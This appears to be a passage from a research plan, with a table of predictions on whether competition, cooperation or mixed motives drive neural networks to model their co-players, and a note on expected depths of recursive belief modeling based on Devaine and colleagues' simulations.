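| Hypothesis | Fixed co-players | Learning co-players | Replayed co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition drives modeling | No effect of the dial | Most modeling with rivals | Most with rivals' copies, if variety is the cause |
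| Cooperation drives modeling | No effect of the dial | Most modeling with partners | Most with partners' copies, if variety is the cause |
| Mixed motives drive modeling | No effect of the dial | Most modeling at middle settings | Most with copies from middle settings, if variety is the cause |
| Only the value of knowing matters | No effect of the dial | Modeling rises with the value, and the dial adds nothing once the value is equal | The same |

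The predictions for fixed co-players are identical because the learning problem is identical. If the results differed, the setup would contain a mistake, such as a reward that leaks into the learner's input.

If training finds what selection favors in the simulations by Devaine and colleagues, networks that learn against rivals should come to represent what the rival believes about them, and perhaps deeper levels. Networks that learn with partners should stop at about depth 2. Partners should also often end up at different depths, because two players both at depth 0 or both at depth 1 failed to coordinate in the simulations. A researcher could check this by running the same belief probes on both members of each pair.
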